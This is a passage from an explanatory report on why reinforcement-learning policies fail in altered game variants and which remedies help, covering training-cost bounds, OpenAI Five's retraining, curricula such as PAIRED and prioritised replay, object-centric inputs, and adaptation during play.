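$$\min\{A^H,\,2^d\},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. With fewer queries, no algorithm has even a 50% chance of finding a policy whose average score is within 0.25 of the best one of a simple (linear) type. For two actions, 30 steps and at least 30 features, the expression is about a billion.

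The games in this family are trees in which every action leads to a new branch, so there are $A^H$ paths from start to finish. One path is optimal in every variant, but each variant also has other optimal paths, so that solving a single variant doesn't reveal the shared one. The small differences in reward are enough to hide the shared path, so the learner has to try the paths one by one.

In this model, the learner can draw variants freely, but the amount of play it needs grows exponentially. This worst-case result proves that some families of similar games are this hard, but it doesn't establish whether Procgen or any other real game belongs to one.

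Reward differences add up over the game, so their size matters. If $H$ is 100 and the rewards differ by at most 0.0001 per step, a policy's total changes by at most 0.01 between variants, so a policy trained in one variant works in all of them. If they differ by 0.01 per step, the total can change by 1, the whole range of possible scores. Malik and colleagues proved a similar exponential bound for variants with the same rewards and slightly different transition probabilities.

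They also found conditions under which the cost stays manageable. The shared policy must be nearly the best from every state, including those the agent reaches only after a mistake. The variants must again have the same deterministic transitions, and the learner needs a way to estimate the best achievable score from any state. It can then choose one action at a time by averaging its estimates over

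$$n = \frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2HA}{\delta}$$

sampled variants at each step. If the shared policy and the estimates are exact, the resulting policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best average score with probability at least $1-\delta$.

This number grows much more slowly than $A^H$ but can still be large. For 100 steps, four actions, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and $\delta$ = 0.05, it is about 9.7 million variants at each of the 100 steps. A real learner may need far fewer, because the formula gives only a number that is sure to be enough. Malik and colleagues describe the result as preliminary and several steps removed from practice.

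### The extra data needed for worst-case changes

Training a policy to withstand the worst possible change may take more data than training it to do well on average, even if it makes only a single decision. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple classification problem. Each input consists of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Inputs in one class scatter around a centre $\theta$ and those in the other around $-\theta$, with independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each number. The squares of the entries of $\theta$ add up to $d$, and $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

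In this model, one labelled example is enough to classify new inputs with at most 1% error. But if an adversary may change each number by up to $\varepsilon$, the learner needs about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to constants and a factor of $\log d$. This holds for every learning algorithm. A rough calculation for a learner that averages its examples shows where the square root comes from:

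1. After averaging $n$ examples (with the sign reversed for those of the second class), the learner has weights $w_i$ equal to $\theta_i$ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. It classifies an input by the sign of $\sum_i w_i x_i$.
2. For a new input of the first class, this sum is about $\sum_i \theta_i^2 = d$ on average.
3. The worst change lowers the sum by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, as in the earlier calculation with pixels. When the noise in the weights is large, this is roughly $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.
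4. The sum stays positive only if that loss is smaller than $d$, so $n$ must be larger than about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, the noise is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. With one example, the sum is about 10,000 before the attack. The attack lowers it by about 10,200, which reverses the answer. With 25 examples, the attack lowers the sum by only about 2,900.

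The Atari network has 28,224 inputs, and the square root of that is 168. The theorem concerns one-step classification with independent noise and leaves out constants, so it doesn't show that an Atari agent needs 168 times more training to resist attacks. The changes it covers are also small and spread over all the inputs, unlike a moved wall. However, the proof uses only one fixed change per class, so the extra data can be necessary even when the change doesn't adapt to the particular classifier.

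The number of examples needed also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every input number is either 1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each number back to 1 or −1 cancels any small change, so one example is enough again. Linear classifiers without the rounding step still need many more. A game with a few flat colours may be closer to this model than to the Gaussian one. If so, cleaning up the image would greatly reduce the training needed.

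### Retraining when the game changes

A developer can instead wait until the game changes and then train again. OpenAI did this repeatedly with OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Its publisher regularly changes the rules, and OpenAI also kept changing the program's inputs, actions and rewards.

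*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called surgery, which let the team continue training after a change instead of starting over. They built a new network that fitted the new version of the game and behaved as much like the old network as possible, then trained it further. For example, if the game gains a new input, setting the weights on that input to zero keeps the network's outputs the same at first. The team performed more than 20 surgeries in ten months, including one that moved the program to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against the champions.

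The team later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version only. A petaflop/s-day, the unit in the table, is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for one day.

| Training | Computation (petaflop/s-days) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, with surgery | 770 ± 50 | 10 months |
| Rerun, from scratch on the final version | 150 ± 5 | 2 months |
| Twenty restarts, if each cost as much as Rerun | About 3,000 | 40 months |

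(The paper's dates for Rerun, 18 May to 12 June 2019, cover less than four weeks, which does not match the two months it gives elsewhere.)

Surgery therefore took about a quarter as long as 20 restarts would have. Berner and colleagues call the 40-month estimate naive, because without surgery they would probably have made fewer changes. Surgery also produced a weaker player. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped it. If the final version had been available from the beginning, one run would have produced a better player with about a fifth of the compute.

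OpenAI Five is also an example of one policy that covers many variants. Berner and colleagues chose heroes at random from a pool of 17 during training. If no hero appears twice in a match, 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of two teams, and the same network played them all. The regular game has 117 heroes, which allow about 2 × 10¹⁶ pairings, but OpenAI Five supported only the 17. It also met many unfamiliar opponents, winning 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public over four days. People abandoned many of those games early, but it still won about 99% of the games they finished.

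Military planners face a similar choice between preparing a policy in advance and solving each new problem as it comes. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a report by the research organisation RAND, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) compared reinforcement learning with operations research for routing aircraft through enemy air defences. Operations research, which solves a precisely stated problem by mathematical optimisation, usually produced better plans, but each plan applies only to the situation it was made for. A trained policy can respond within seconds when a new threat appears, and Scholl and colleagues recommend using it for a first response while operators work out a better plan.

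An earlier RAND report, *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), said that trained algorithms "should be able to deal with" different numbers and locations of aircraft and defences fairly easily. That expectation was based on highly simplified missions, and the losses that some agents suffered in Boxing and Space Invaders when objects changed position are a reason to test it before relying on it. The report also said it was unclear how much computation would be needed for realistic missions, with dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites.

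### If the variables act separately

The count of 9,765,625 treats every combination as a new problem, but this may be unnecessary. Take a standard version of the ten-variable game and change one variable at a time. Each variable has four other values, so this gives 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 variants. Let $f(c)$ be something the policy has to get right in variant $c$, such as how far the ball drifts before it lands. The variables act separately if

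$$f(c) = f(c_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{10}\Delta_i(c_i),$$

where $c_0$ is the standard version and $\Delta_i(c_i)$ is the effect of changing only variable $i$. The 41 variants then provide all the information needed for the other 9,765,584.

If all ten variables changed together, five variants would be enough to show every value once. But the speed of the ball would then always change with, say, the colour of the background, and the policy could infer the speed from the colour. Changing one variable at a time prevents this.

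The formula fails when variables interact. In the paddle game, suppose the wind carries a ball two columns to the left during its fall. Doubling the ball's speed in still air doesn't change where it lands. A fast ball in the wind spends half as long in the air, so it drifts only one column. A policy that added the two separate effects would expect a drift of two columns and put the paddle in the wrong place.

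If the variables interact only in pairs, $f$ has 41 + 45 × 16 = 761 unknown values, because there are 45 pairs and each has 16 combinations of non-standard values. Adding interactions among three variables raises the number to 8,441. Both numbers are far below 9,765,625, so a few interactions do not make the problem hopeless.

Layouts and opponents interacted in Samvelyan's experiment. The worst layout and the worst opponent did not make the worst combination, as they would have if their effects on regret had simply added up.

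For small changes in a smooth game, the variables act almost separately. Near the standard version, a smooth function is nearly a straight line in each variable, and interactions between variables appear only in terms that depend on the square of the distance from that version. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* uses this to train on one variant alone. For each recorded step of play, the method calculates how the next state and reward would have differed under slightly different physics, and adds the result to the training data. For example, if the wind moves a ball sideways by 0.2 columns per step, adding 0.2 to the ball's new column turns a step recorded in still air into a step in the wind.

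For a fixed policy, the error in the estimated values is at most proportional to the square of the distance from the training variant. The method requires the agent to observe the environment variables and to know how the transitions and rewards change with them. This is realistic for friction or mass when the equations of motion are known. The method doesn't work for a wall that blocks the ball in one position and lets it pass in another, because the outcome changes abruptly.

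Experiments with simulated machines partly support training on a sample of combinations. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) used six control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making simulated robots run and hop. At the start of each episode, they drew every physical parameter independently from a range around its normal value. Agents trained this way with ordinary algorithms coped fairly well with new combinations from the same ranges, but did worse when the parameters came from outside them.

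These experiments already included random combinations in training, so they do not show whether changing one variable at a time would have been enough. A test of that would train agents on the 41 variants and then have them play variants in which several variables change together. The agents also received the state of the machine as a short list of numbers. Agents that learn from pixels would first have to learn which parts of the image correspond to each variable.

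### What faster simulators change

Playing many variants of a game now takes much less time. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote Atari games so that thousands of copies run on the same GPU that trains the network. On one A100 GPU, an agent finishes 100 million steps in under an hour when it sees pixels, or in under 17 minutes when it receives a list of objects. A few lines of code can change walls, speeds or rewards, and the researchers consider large sweeps over game variants practical on modest hardware.

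Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PlayTrain*, reduced the work of writing the variants. A large language model writes each game in JavaScript and usually needs only one more prompt to produce a modified version. On a machine with four H100 GPUs, agents with a small network trained at an average of 1.07 million steps per second. Agents with the larger network and the PPO algorithm, as in the Procgen study, trained at 68,000 steps per second. At that speed, 200 million steps take about 3.3 GPU-hours, compared with 24 in 2019, but *PlayTrain* used newer GPUs and copies of the original games.

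Even at these speeds, training separately on each of the 9,765,625 variants for 17 minutes on one GPU would take over 300 GPU-years. But a single policy that played each variant once, for 128 steps as in CoinRun, would need only 1.25 billion steps, or about 12.5 GPU-hours at JAXtari's speed from pixels. Playing each variant 100 times would take about 52 GPU-days. That may not be enough practice to learn every variant, but the policy can also use what it learns in the others.

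With 20 variables instead of ten, visiting each variant just once would take nearly 14,000 GPU-years. A simulator that runs 12 times faster can cover only one or two more variables with five values each in the same time. Faster simulation therefore helps most when the policy can learn from a sample of the variants.

Simulators don't help when each variant has to exist physically. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* gives the example of complex robots, which take a lot of engineering and expensive hardware to build. If setting up and recording one variant takes a day, the 41 variants would take six weeks, the 761 needed for pairwise interactions would take about two years, and the full set would take more than 26,000 years.

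Training on every version of a game is impractical when each combination of variables needs its own policy, or when many variables interact and each variant is slow to build or run. It can also be impractical when the policy must withstand the worst case, because finding rare failures means sampling so many variants. It is practical for a game like CoinRun, where a program can generate unlimited levels and good average performance is enough. In CoinRun, the agents trained on unlimited levels did best on new levels and trained for no longer than the others.

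## Which training methods make policies less brittle, and by how much?

Since training can seldom cover every variant, most remedies are meant to get more out of the variants it does include. Some change how the network learns from each image. Others choose the training variants more carefully, or build knowledge of the game into the policy. A policy can also keep adapting while it plays. Researchers have tested these methods on different games with different scoring systems, so their gains are hard to compare.

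### Regularisation and fine-tuning on Atari

Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) combined two standard forms, L2 regularisation and dropout, in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. L2 regularisation adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$ to the quantity that training minimises, where the $\theta_i$ are the network's weights. A weight stays large only if it reduces the prediction error enough to offset the penalty. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, so the network can't rely on just a few of them.

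Many Atari games came with extra modes and difficulty settings. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. After 50 million frames of training on the default settings, DQN scored 31.4. When some cars sped up and slowed down, the same policy scored 15.8, about half the score of an agent trained on that version. With faster and denser traffic, it scored 0.2. Its scores in the faster versions had risen early in training, then fallen as training on the default game continued, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

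The table gives average scores over five runs. Fine-tuning here means training the network for another 50 million frames on the new version.

| New version | No further training: ordinary / regularised | Fine-tuned: ordinary / regularised | From scratch: 50 million / 100 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster and denser traffic | 0.2 / 5.8 | 22.5 / 25.4 | 4.8 / 7.5 |
| Freeway, changing speeds | 15.8 / 20.6 | 31.4 / 32.2 | 29.9 / 32.8 |
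| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 / 117 | 497 / 4,105 | 1,425 / 5,027 |
| Hero, starting at level 10 | 34 / 30 | 93 / 211 | 326 / 324 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 / 31 | 69 / 96 | 68 / 55 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 / 456 | 926 / 1,034 | 754 / 980 |

Without further training, regularisation raised the score in seven of the nine versions tested, but several of these gains were well within the variation between runs. In Freeway, the score rose from 0.2 to 5.8, but an agent that just repeats the best single action scores 5.0.

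Regularisation was more useful as preparation for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned regularised network beat the fine-tuned ordinary one in all nine versions. In six of them, it also beat an agent that had trained on the new version for all 100 million frames, though sometimes by small margins. But when Hero started at level 10, both fine-tuned agents did worse than an agent trained from scratch, so earlier training can also reduce performance.

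### Altering the training images

Image augmentation changes training images in ways that shouldn't affect the right action, for example by shifting them a few pixels or blending in an unrelated picture. The policy therefore trains on many images that the game would never produce.

Agents that plan with a learned model of the game need extra care. Such an agent encodes each image as a list of numbers, predicts how the list will change, and bases each further prediction on the last one. An unfamiliar background distorts the first list, and the error can grow with every predicted step. The method of Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, trains the model to resist this:

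1. Take a batch of short recorded stretches of play and shift the images slightly. In half of the stretches, also blend an unrelated picture into the opening image.
2. Encode the opening images and let the model predict the steps that follow. Train it so that each prediction matches the encoding of the actual later image, which has only the slight shift.
3. Train the encoder to give an image nearly the same code with and without the blended picture.

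Park and colleagues trained agents on clean images, then tested them under seven kinds of visual distraction without further training. The tests covered six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which agents balance and move simulated bodies, and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 are existing agents that learn a model of their environment. SRM was the best of the other methods.

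| Agent | Control Suite, average score | Robosuite, average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 778 | 132 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 768 | 98 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 |

VIGOR clearly improved both agents it was added to, but its lead over SRM is less certain. On Robosuite, it leads by 44% when all scores are averaged but by only 16% when just the middle half are, and the confidence intervals then overlap. Much of the 44% lead therefore comes from a minority of high scores.

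The strength of augmentation matters too. On two Control Suite tasks, agents trained only on strongly altered images reached 48% of VIGOR's score, while agents trained only on slightly shifted images reached 83%. On two Robosuite tasks, where the distractions are more severe, the agents trained on strongly altered images did better, reaching 62% of VIGOR's score compared with 47% for those trained on slightly shifted images.

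Replacing the blended pictures with other strong alterations still gave good results, and Park and colleagues conclude that consistency between predictions matters more than the choice of alteration. But all the alterations they tried change only appearance. Rotated cameras remained difficult, and VIGOR does not address changed dynamics.

Augmentation also requires someone to decide in advance which features don't matter. In Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts change colour when the player can eat them, so training a policy to ignore colour could remove information it needs.

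### Randomising the environment variables

Domain randomisation draws the environment variables at random for each training episode. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average return,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\left[J(\pi,c)\right],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of variants that the designer chose and $J(\pi,c)$ is the policy's average return in variant $c$.

A policy that can't tell the variants apart has to act the same way in all of them, even when they require different actions. Suppose half the episodes in the paddle game have no wind, and half have the invisible wind from the first section. With the ball in column 8 and the paddle in column 7, "right" catches the ball in still air and "left" catches it in the wind. A policy that sees only these two positions can't be right more than half the time on average, however long it trains.

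The designer also has to choose the ranges. Narrow ranges leave out variants that the policy may meet later, while wide ones can make the game too hard for an untrained agent to learn anything. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) let the ranges grow during training. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, starts from a single setting and regularly tests the policy at the edges of the current ranges. In the paddle game, training might start with every ball at speed 1. Once the policy catches enough balls, the upper limit rises to 1.1, and later to 1.2 if the policy copes with 1.1. If it does badly at an edge, the range shrinks.

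Akkaya and colleagues used this method to train policies entirely in simulation, then used those policies to solve a Rubik's Cube with a physical five-fingered hand. They report that the method greatly improved transfer from simulation to the real hand, both for the policy that moved the fingers and for the network that estimated the cube's position from camera images. A real hand differs from any simulator in many small ways at once, so this is a harder test than new environments from the training generator. But the method can widen only the ranges of variables already in the simulator.

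### Choosing levels by regret

Random sampling spends many episodes on levels that the agent has already mastered or that nobody could solve. Regret offers a way to avoid both. It is the best achievable return on a level minus the agent's own return:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = V_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - V_\theta(\pi),$$

where $\theta$ describes the level, $V_\theta$ is the average return on it, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for it.

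The best achievable return is usually unknown. PAIRED, the algorithm introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), estimates it with a second agent. The agent that researchers want to train is the protagonist, the second agent is the antagonist, and a third network generates the levels. Suppose the generator produces these three mazes:

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Estimated regret |
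|---|---|---|---|
| Short, open path | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Long path with many turns | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One update then goes as follows:

1. The generator builds a maze, and both agents play it.
2. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's return from the antagonist's to estimate the regret.
3. The protagonist learns to reduce this number, while the antagonist and the generator learn to increase it.

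The generator gets a reward of 6 for the long maze and nothing for the others, so it learns to build more mazes like the long one. As the protagonist masters them, the estimated regret falls and the generator has to build harder ones. A generator that tried to minimise the protagonist's return would choose the maze with the walled-off goal, from which the protagonist can't learn anything. In the paper's experiments, protagonists trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained with that kind of generator or with domain randomisation.

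If all three networks reach an equilibrium, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret:

$$\pi \in \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta \in \Theta}\,\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi).$$

The guarantee covers only $\Theta$, the set of levels the generator can make. On the standard CoinRun levels, for example, an agent that just runs right and avoids every obstacle has zero regret, so training to minimize regret would not teach it to look for the coin.

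The guarantee can also be weak within $\Theta$. Suppose missing information makes a regret of 5 unavoidable on one level. A policy with a regret of 5 on every other level still meets the criterion, because its maximum regret is no higher. Training neural networks may also never reach the equilibrium, as with self-play.

### Replaying the most useful levels

Prioritised level replay needs no generator network or second agent. It draws levels at random, gives each a score, and keeps those with high scores for later. In the version that Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, used, a level's score after an episode of $T$ steps is

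$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\max(0,\delta_k).$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the difference between how well the agent did at step $k$ and what its value estimate predicted. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to errors at later steps. Only better-than-predicted results count, because they suggest that the agent can do better on this level than its value estimate indicates.

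Suppose the store holds three levels with scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which the agent last played 10, 40 and 50 draws ago. Half of the time, the program draws a new random level. Otherwise it replays a stored one, with a probability that depends 70% on the scores and 30% on the time since the last visit. If both parts are proportional to the numbers given, the probabilities are:

- First level: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59
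- Second level: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26
- Third level: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

After the agent trains on the chosen level, the program updates the level's score. As the agent's value estimates there become accurate, the surprises shrink and the program picks other levels more often. The share of picks given to levels the agent hasn't visited in a long time keeps old scores from going out of date.

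This score can differ greatly from true regret. If an agent always runs past a coin in the middle of the level and has learned to correctly predict no reward there, the score is zero even though the regret is as large as possible. The program will therefore rarely select that level.

Güzel and colleagues applied the method to agents trained entirely inside a world model, a network that predicts the next image and reward. They trained the world model on a million recorded steps from 200 levels of each of seven Procgen games. Inside the model, a "level" is a starting image and the number of steps to simulate from it. The table compares agents trained on random and prioritised choices of these levels. Scores are averages of three runs on game levels outside the recordings.

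| Game | Random choice | Prioritised choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.36 | 6.20 | 16% |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 5.15 | 19% |
| Jumper | 4.11 | 5.78 | 41% |
| Maze | 4.62 | 5.41 | 17% |
| CaveFlyer | 3.02 | 3.87 | 28% |
| Heist | 2.19 | 2.91 | 33% |
| Miner | 4.55 | 5.61 | 23% |

With random choice, imagined play did only about as well as the best method that learned directly from the recordings, so nearly all of the improvement over those methods depended on the prioritisation. Güzel and colleagues report a 35% lead over the best such method in Maze, but their scores of 5.41 and 4.32 make it 25%. Training the world model took ten hours, and each run then took about four days on one consumer graphics card. The world model can generate only what the recordings support, so an agent is unlikely to learn new rules from it.

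### Choosing layouts and partners together

In multiplayer games, a curriculum can choose the other players as well as the layout. MAESTRO, which Samvelyan describes for competitive two-player games, keeps earlier versions of the agent as opponents. For each opponent, it stores the layouts on which the agent showed high regret, and training returns to the pairs of opponent and layout with the highest regret.

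*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) adapted this approach to the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*. A program generated 6,000 small kitchens and checked that the cooks could reach everything they needed. Training then favoured the partners and kitchens with which the agent scored lowest, regardless of its estimated regret.

When paired with a program that imitates human players in five kitchens outside the training set, this agent scored higher than agents trained with MAESTRO, prioritised replay or domain randomisation. In a study with 20 people, it had the highest average score in every kitchen but the hardest. When separately trained agents played together, both regret-based methods did worse than domain randomisation. So a curriculum that selects training tasks using the wrong measure can do worse than random selection.

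A pair that coordinates badly earns less than it could, and this loss is part of its regret. You and colleagues nevertheless argue that regret is unsuitable for cooperation because it ignores how well the players work together. The methods in the experiment estimated regret from better-than-expected results, much like the formula above, so the estimate may have failed rather than regret itself. MAESTRO's stores did fill up with easier kitchens as training went on. You and colleagues acknowledge that choosing kitchens by low score can keep sending the agent to ones that are too hard to learn from.

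### Showing the policy objects instead of pixels

A designer can also remove misleading details before the policy sees them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) used a detector to find the objects in each Atari frame and blacked out everything else. They trained PPO agents on several versions of these masked frames. The agents' results were very different across versions in the Pong variant where the enemy's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent.

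| What the agent receives | Ordinary Pong | Enemy stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Full greyscale screen | 21 | −4.4 |
| Objects as they look on the screen | 21 | 20.0 |
| Objects as white boxes | 21 | 11.3 |
| Objects coloured by type | 21 | 8.3 |
| A separate black-and-white picture for each type | 21 | 12.4 |
| A list of object positions and other properties | 21 | −21.0 |

The agent that used the list, which contains the objects without any background, lost every point in the variant, so identifying the objects was not enough to prevent the shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the pictures helped because convolutional networks favour nearby cues, and the ball comes close to the agent's paddle while the enemy doesn't. The results for white boxes and for separate pictures had reported ranges from about −2 to 20, so the effect isn't reliable. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026),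 in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, later studied the separate pictures as a general way to reduce shortcuts.

Object inputs generally helped more when colours changed than when the rules did. Let $\varphi$ be the step that turns a screen image $x$ into white boxes. If the game recolours a car and the detector still finds it, the new image $x'$ gives the same boxes, so

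$$\pi(\varphi(x')) = \pi(\varphi(x)).$$

A changed rule leaves the boxes the same, so the policy makes the same choice as before, even though the right action may now be different. In the paddle game, the boxes look the same with or without the invisible wind, so the policy makes the same mistakes as before. In Freeway, the object-based agents also lost much of their score when Blüml and colleagues changed how the cars moved.

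Hiding the background can make a policy more brittle. In River Raid, the player flies a plane along a winding river, and the masks remove the riverbanks. In the ordinary game, the picture-based object agents scored about 7,900 to 8,200, and an agent that saw the whole screen scored 7,800. When the experimenters straightened the river, the object agents scored only 2,700 to 2,900, while the full-screen agent scored 6,700. The object agents may have learned the river's usual course from other cues, which no longer worked on a straight river.

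*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) examines another option, which is to describe objects by their positions relative to each other. If the paddle policy receives only the difference $d = b - p$ between the ball's column and the paddle's, a ball in column 15 with the paddle in column 12 looks the same as a ball in column 8 with the paddle in column 5. What a policy learns on the left half of the screen therefore also applies on the right. This representation helps with positions missing from training, but not with the wind, which moves the boundary from $d = 0$ to $d = 2$.

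### Building in the equations of motion

Policies can handle some rule changes if their input specifies which rules apply. The method from *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* gives the policy the variables that describe the environment and calculates extra training steps from known equations (explained in the section on training costs).

The experiments compared the new method with ordinary training on one setting and with domain randomisation over nearby settings. Domain randomisation should be hard to beat, because it trains on the real variants while the new method only approximates them. On several simulated control tasks, the new method and domain randomisation did about equally well, and both usually beat ordinary training. On a pendulum task, the new method did much better than domain randomisation for some targets.

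However, the approximation gets worse further from the training setting. For a simulated cheetah that had to run at a given speed, ordinary training gave the best results once the target speed exceeded 2.6, even though the other two methods used more varied training data.

### Adapting during play

The methods so far prepare a policy before it plays a variant. Some variants look exactly like the training game until the agent acts, so it may also have to adapt while it plays.

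**Memory.** Suppose an episode of the paddle game now has ten balls, the wind is the same for all of them, and each ball starts in column 8 with the paddle in column 7. If wind and still air are equally likely, a policy without memory catches five balls on average. A policy that remembers where the first ball landed can catch the other nine, for an average of 9.5. It needs no new training during play, but it must already have trained on episodes with and without wind to learn how to respond to each. The variant also has to last long enough for the policy to detect it, and the first mistake must not end the game. Akkaya and colleagues report clear signs of this kind of adaptation in their networks with memory, which had trained across many randomised simulations.

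**Search.** An agent with a correct simulator of the variant can simulate each move before choosing one. In the paddle game, two simulated drops show whether left or right catches the ball, even if the policy would pick the wrong one. Longer games take much more computation to search. Four actions over ten steps give 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences, so practical programs use learned networks to select which ones to examine. KataGo searched with the exact rules of Go and still lost to cyclic attacks.

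Search that uses the old game's rules repeats the old mistake, because it will always choose to move right if its simulator has no wind. Learned models may fail in the same way. TD-MPC2 plans with a learned model, and it had the lowest average of the nine methods on both sets of tasks in Park and colleagues' comparison, though two methods without planning scored within a point of it on Robosuite.

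**Further learning.** Training can continue in the new version if the agent receives rewards there and failing for a while is acceptable. In Freeway's faster traffic, the score of Farebrother and colleagues' regularised network rose from 5.8 to 20.2 after 10 million more frames. At the console's normal speed of 60 frames per second, that is about 46 hours of play, and the full 50 million frames would take nearly ten days. A fast simulator can get through that much play quickly, but a physical robot can't. The network may also lose some of its skill at the original game.

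**Falling back on a safe action.** An agent can also check whether a state looks unfamiliar and, if so, take a safe action instead of following its policy. It could do this by measuring how much several policies trained on different levels disagree, which LEEP uses to decide when to act more randomly. The designer has to choose how unfamiliar a state must look to trigger the safe action. If the check wrongly flags 1% of familiar states, the agent will take the safe action unnecessarily about ten times in a game of 1,000 decisions.

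An unfamiliar appearance also doesn't reliably predict that the policy will choose wrongly. A new background may trigger the alarm even when the policy would have played well, while the invisible wind doesn't trigger it because every state looks normal. Comparing the ball's predicted and actual landing points would reveal the wind, but only after the first miss. The alarm helps only if a safe action exists. A delivery robot can usually stop and wait, but a Pong player that stands still loses the point.

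### How the four families compare

| Family | Changes it can handle | Best evidence | Cost and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation, augmentation and fine-tuning | Mainly appearance; fine-tuning also handles changed rules | VIGOR raised TD-MPC2's average from 599 to 778 and from 40 to 132; regularised fine-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in all nine Atari versions | Little extra work for regularisation, but millions of frames for fine-tuning; augmentation can remove useful information |
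| Choosing training variants | Any change the generator or simulator can produce | A real robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube after training in simulation; prioritised replay raised scores by 16% to 41% in seven Procgen games | A simulator or world model and many episodes; no protection against variants that nobody included |
| Built-in structure | Recolouring and some shortcuts with object inputs; small, smooth rule changes with known equations | In Pong with a still enemy, agents that saw objects as pictures scored 8 to 20, against −4 with the full screen | An object detector or equations of motion; object inputs failed on a straightened river |
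| Adaptation during play | Hidden or lasting changes, including changed rules | Signs of adaptation in the robot hand's networks with memory; 5.8 to 20.2 in Freeway after 10 million frames of further learning | Depending on the method, time to observe, a correct simulator, new rewards or a safe action; early mistakes may be fatal |

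## Do large pretrained models have the same weakness?

The agents in earlier sections learned mainly by playing the game or by copying someone who did. A large language model trains on huge amounts of text and code, and often images, before anyone gives it a game, so it may start with information about what a wall is, how Pong works and what wind does to a ball.

If a large language model playing the paddle game reads that wind now carries every ball two columns to the left, it can probably work out where to put the paddle from that sentence alone. A policy trained only by play can't use a windsock that never appeared in its training. If nobody mentions the wind, the language model can still see where the first ball lands, note the drift and adjust for it on the second.

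Prior knowledge can also mislead a model. In a well-known variant of Nim, whoever takes the last counter loses instead of winning. With heaps of 1 and 2, the winning move under the usual rule is to take one counter from the larger heap, which leaves 1 and 1. Under the reversed rule that move loses, and the player should instead take both counters from the larger heap. A model trained on many explanations of ordinary Nim might give the usual strategy even when the prompt states the new rule.

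A language model needs a harness to play a game. This program shows the model the state of the game, carries out its chosen actions and determines how much of the earlier play it can still see. The policy consists of the model and the harness together, so changing the harness changes the policy and can change the score by a large amount.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish reusing a learning method from reusing a trained policy. DreamerV3, for example, used one training configuration for more than 150 tasks but learned a separate policy for each. Using a pretrained model with the same weights in every game is a stronger kind of reuse. But Luo and colleagues point out that sharing a network doesn't by itself prove that skill carries over.

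### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation made to test how AI systems handle unfamiliar situations. At each step, the player receives the legal actions and a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal.

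The score depends on how many actions the player needs. In the version that The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes, a completed level earns

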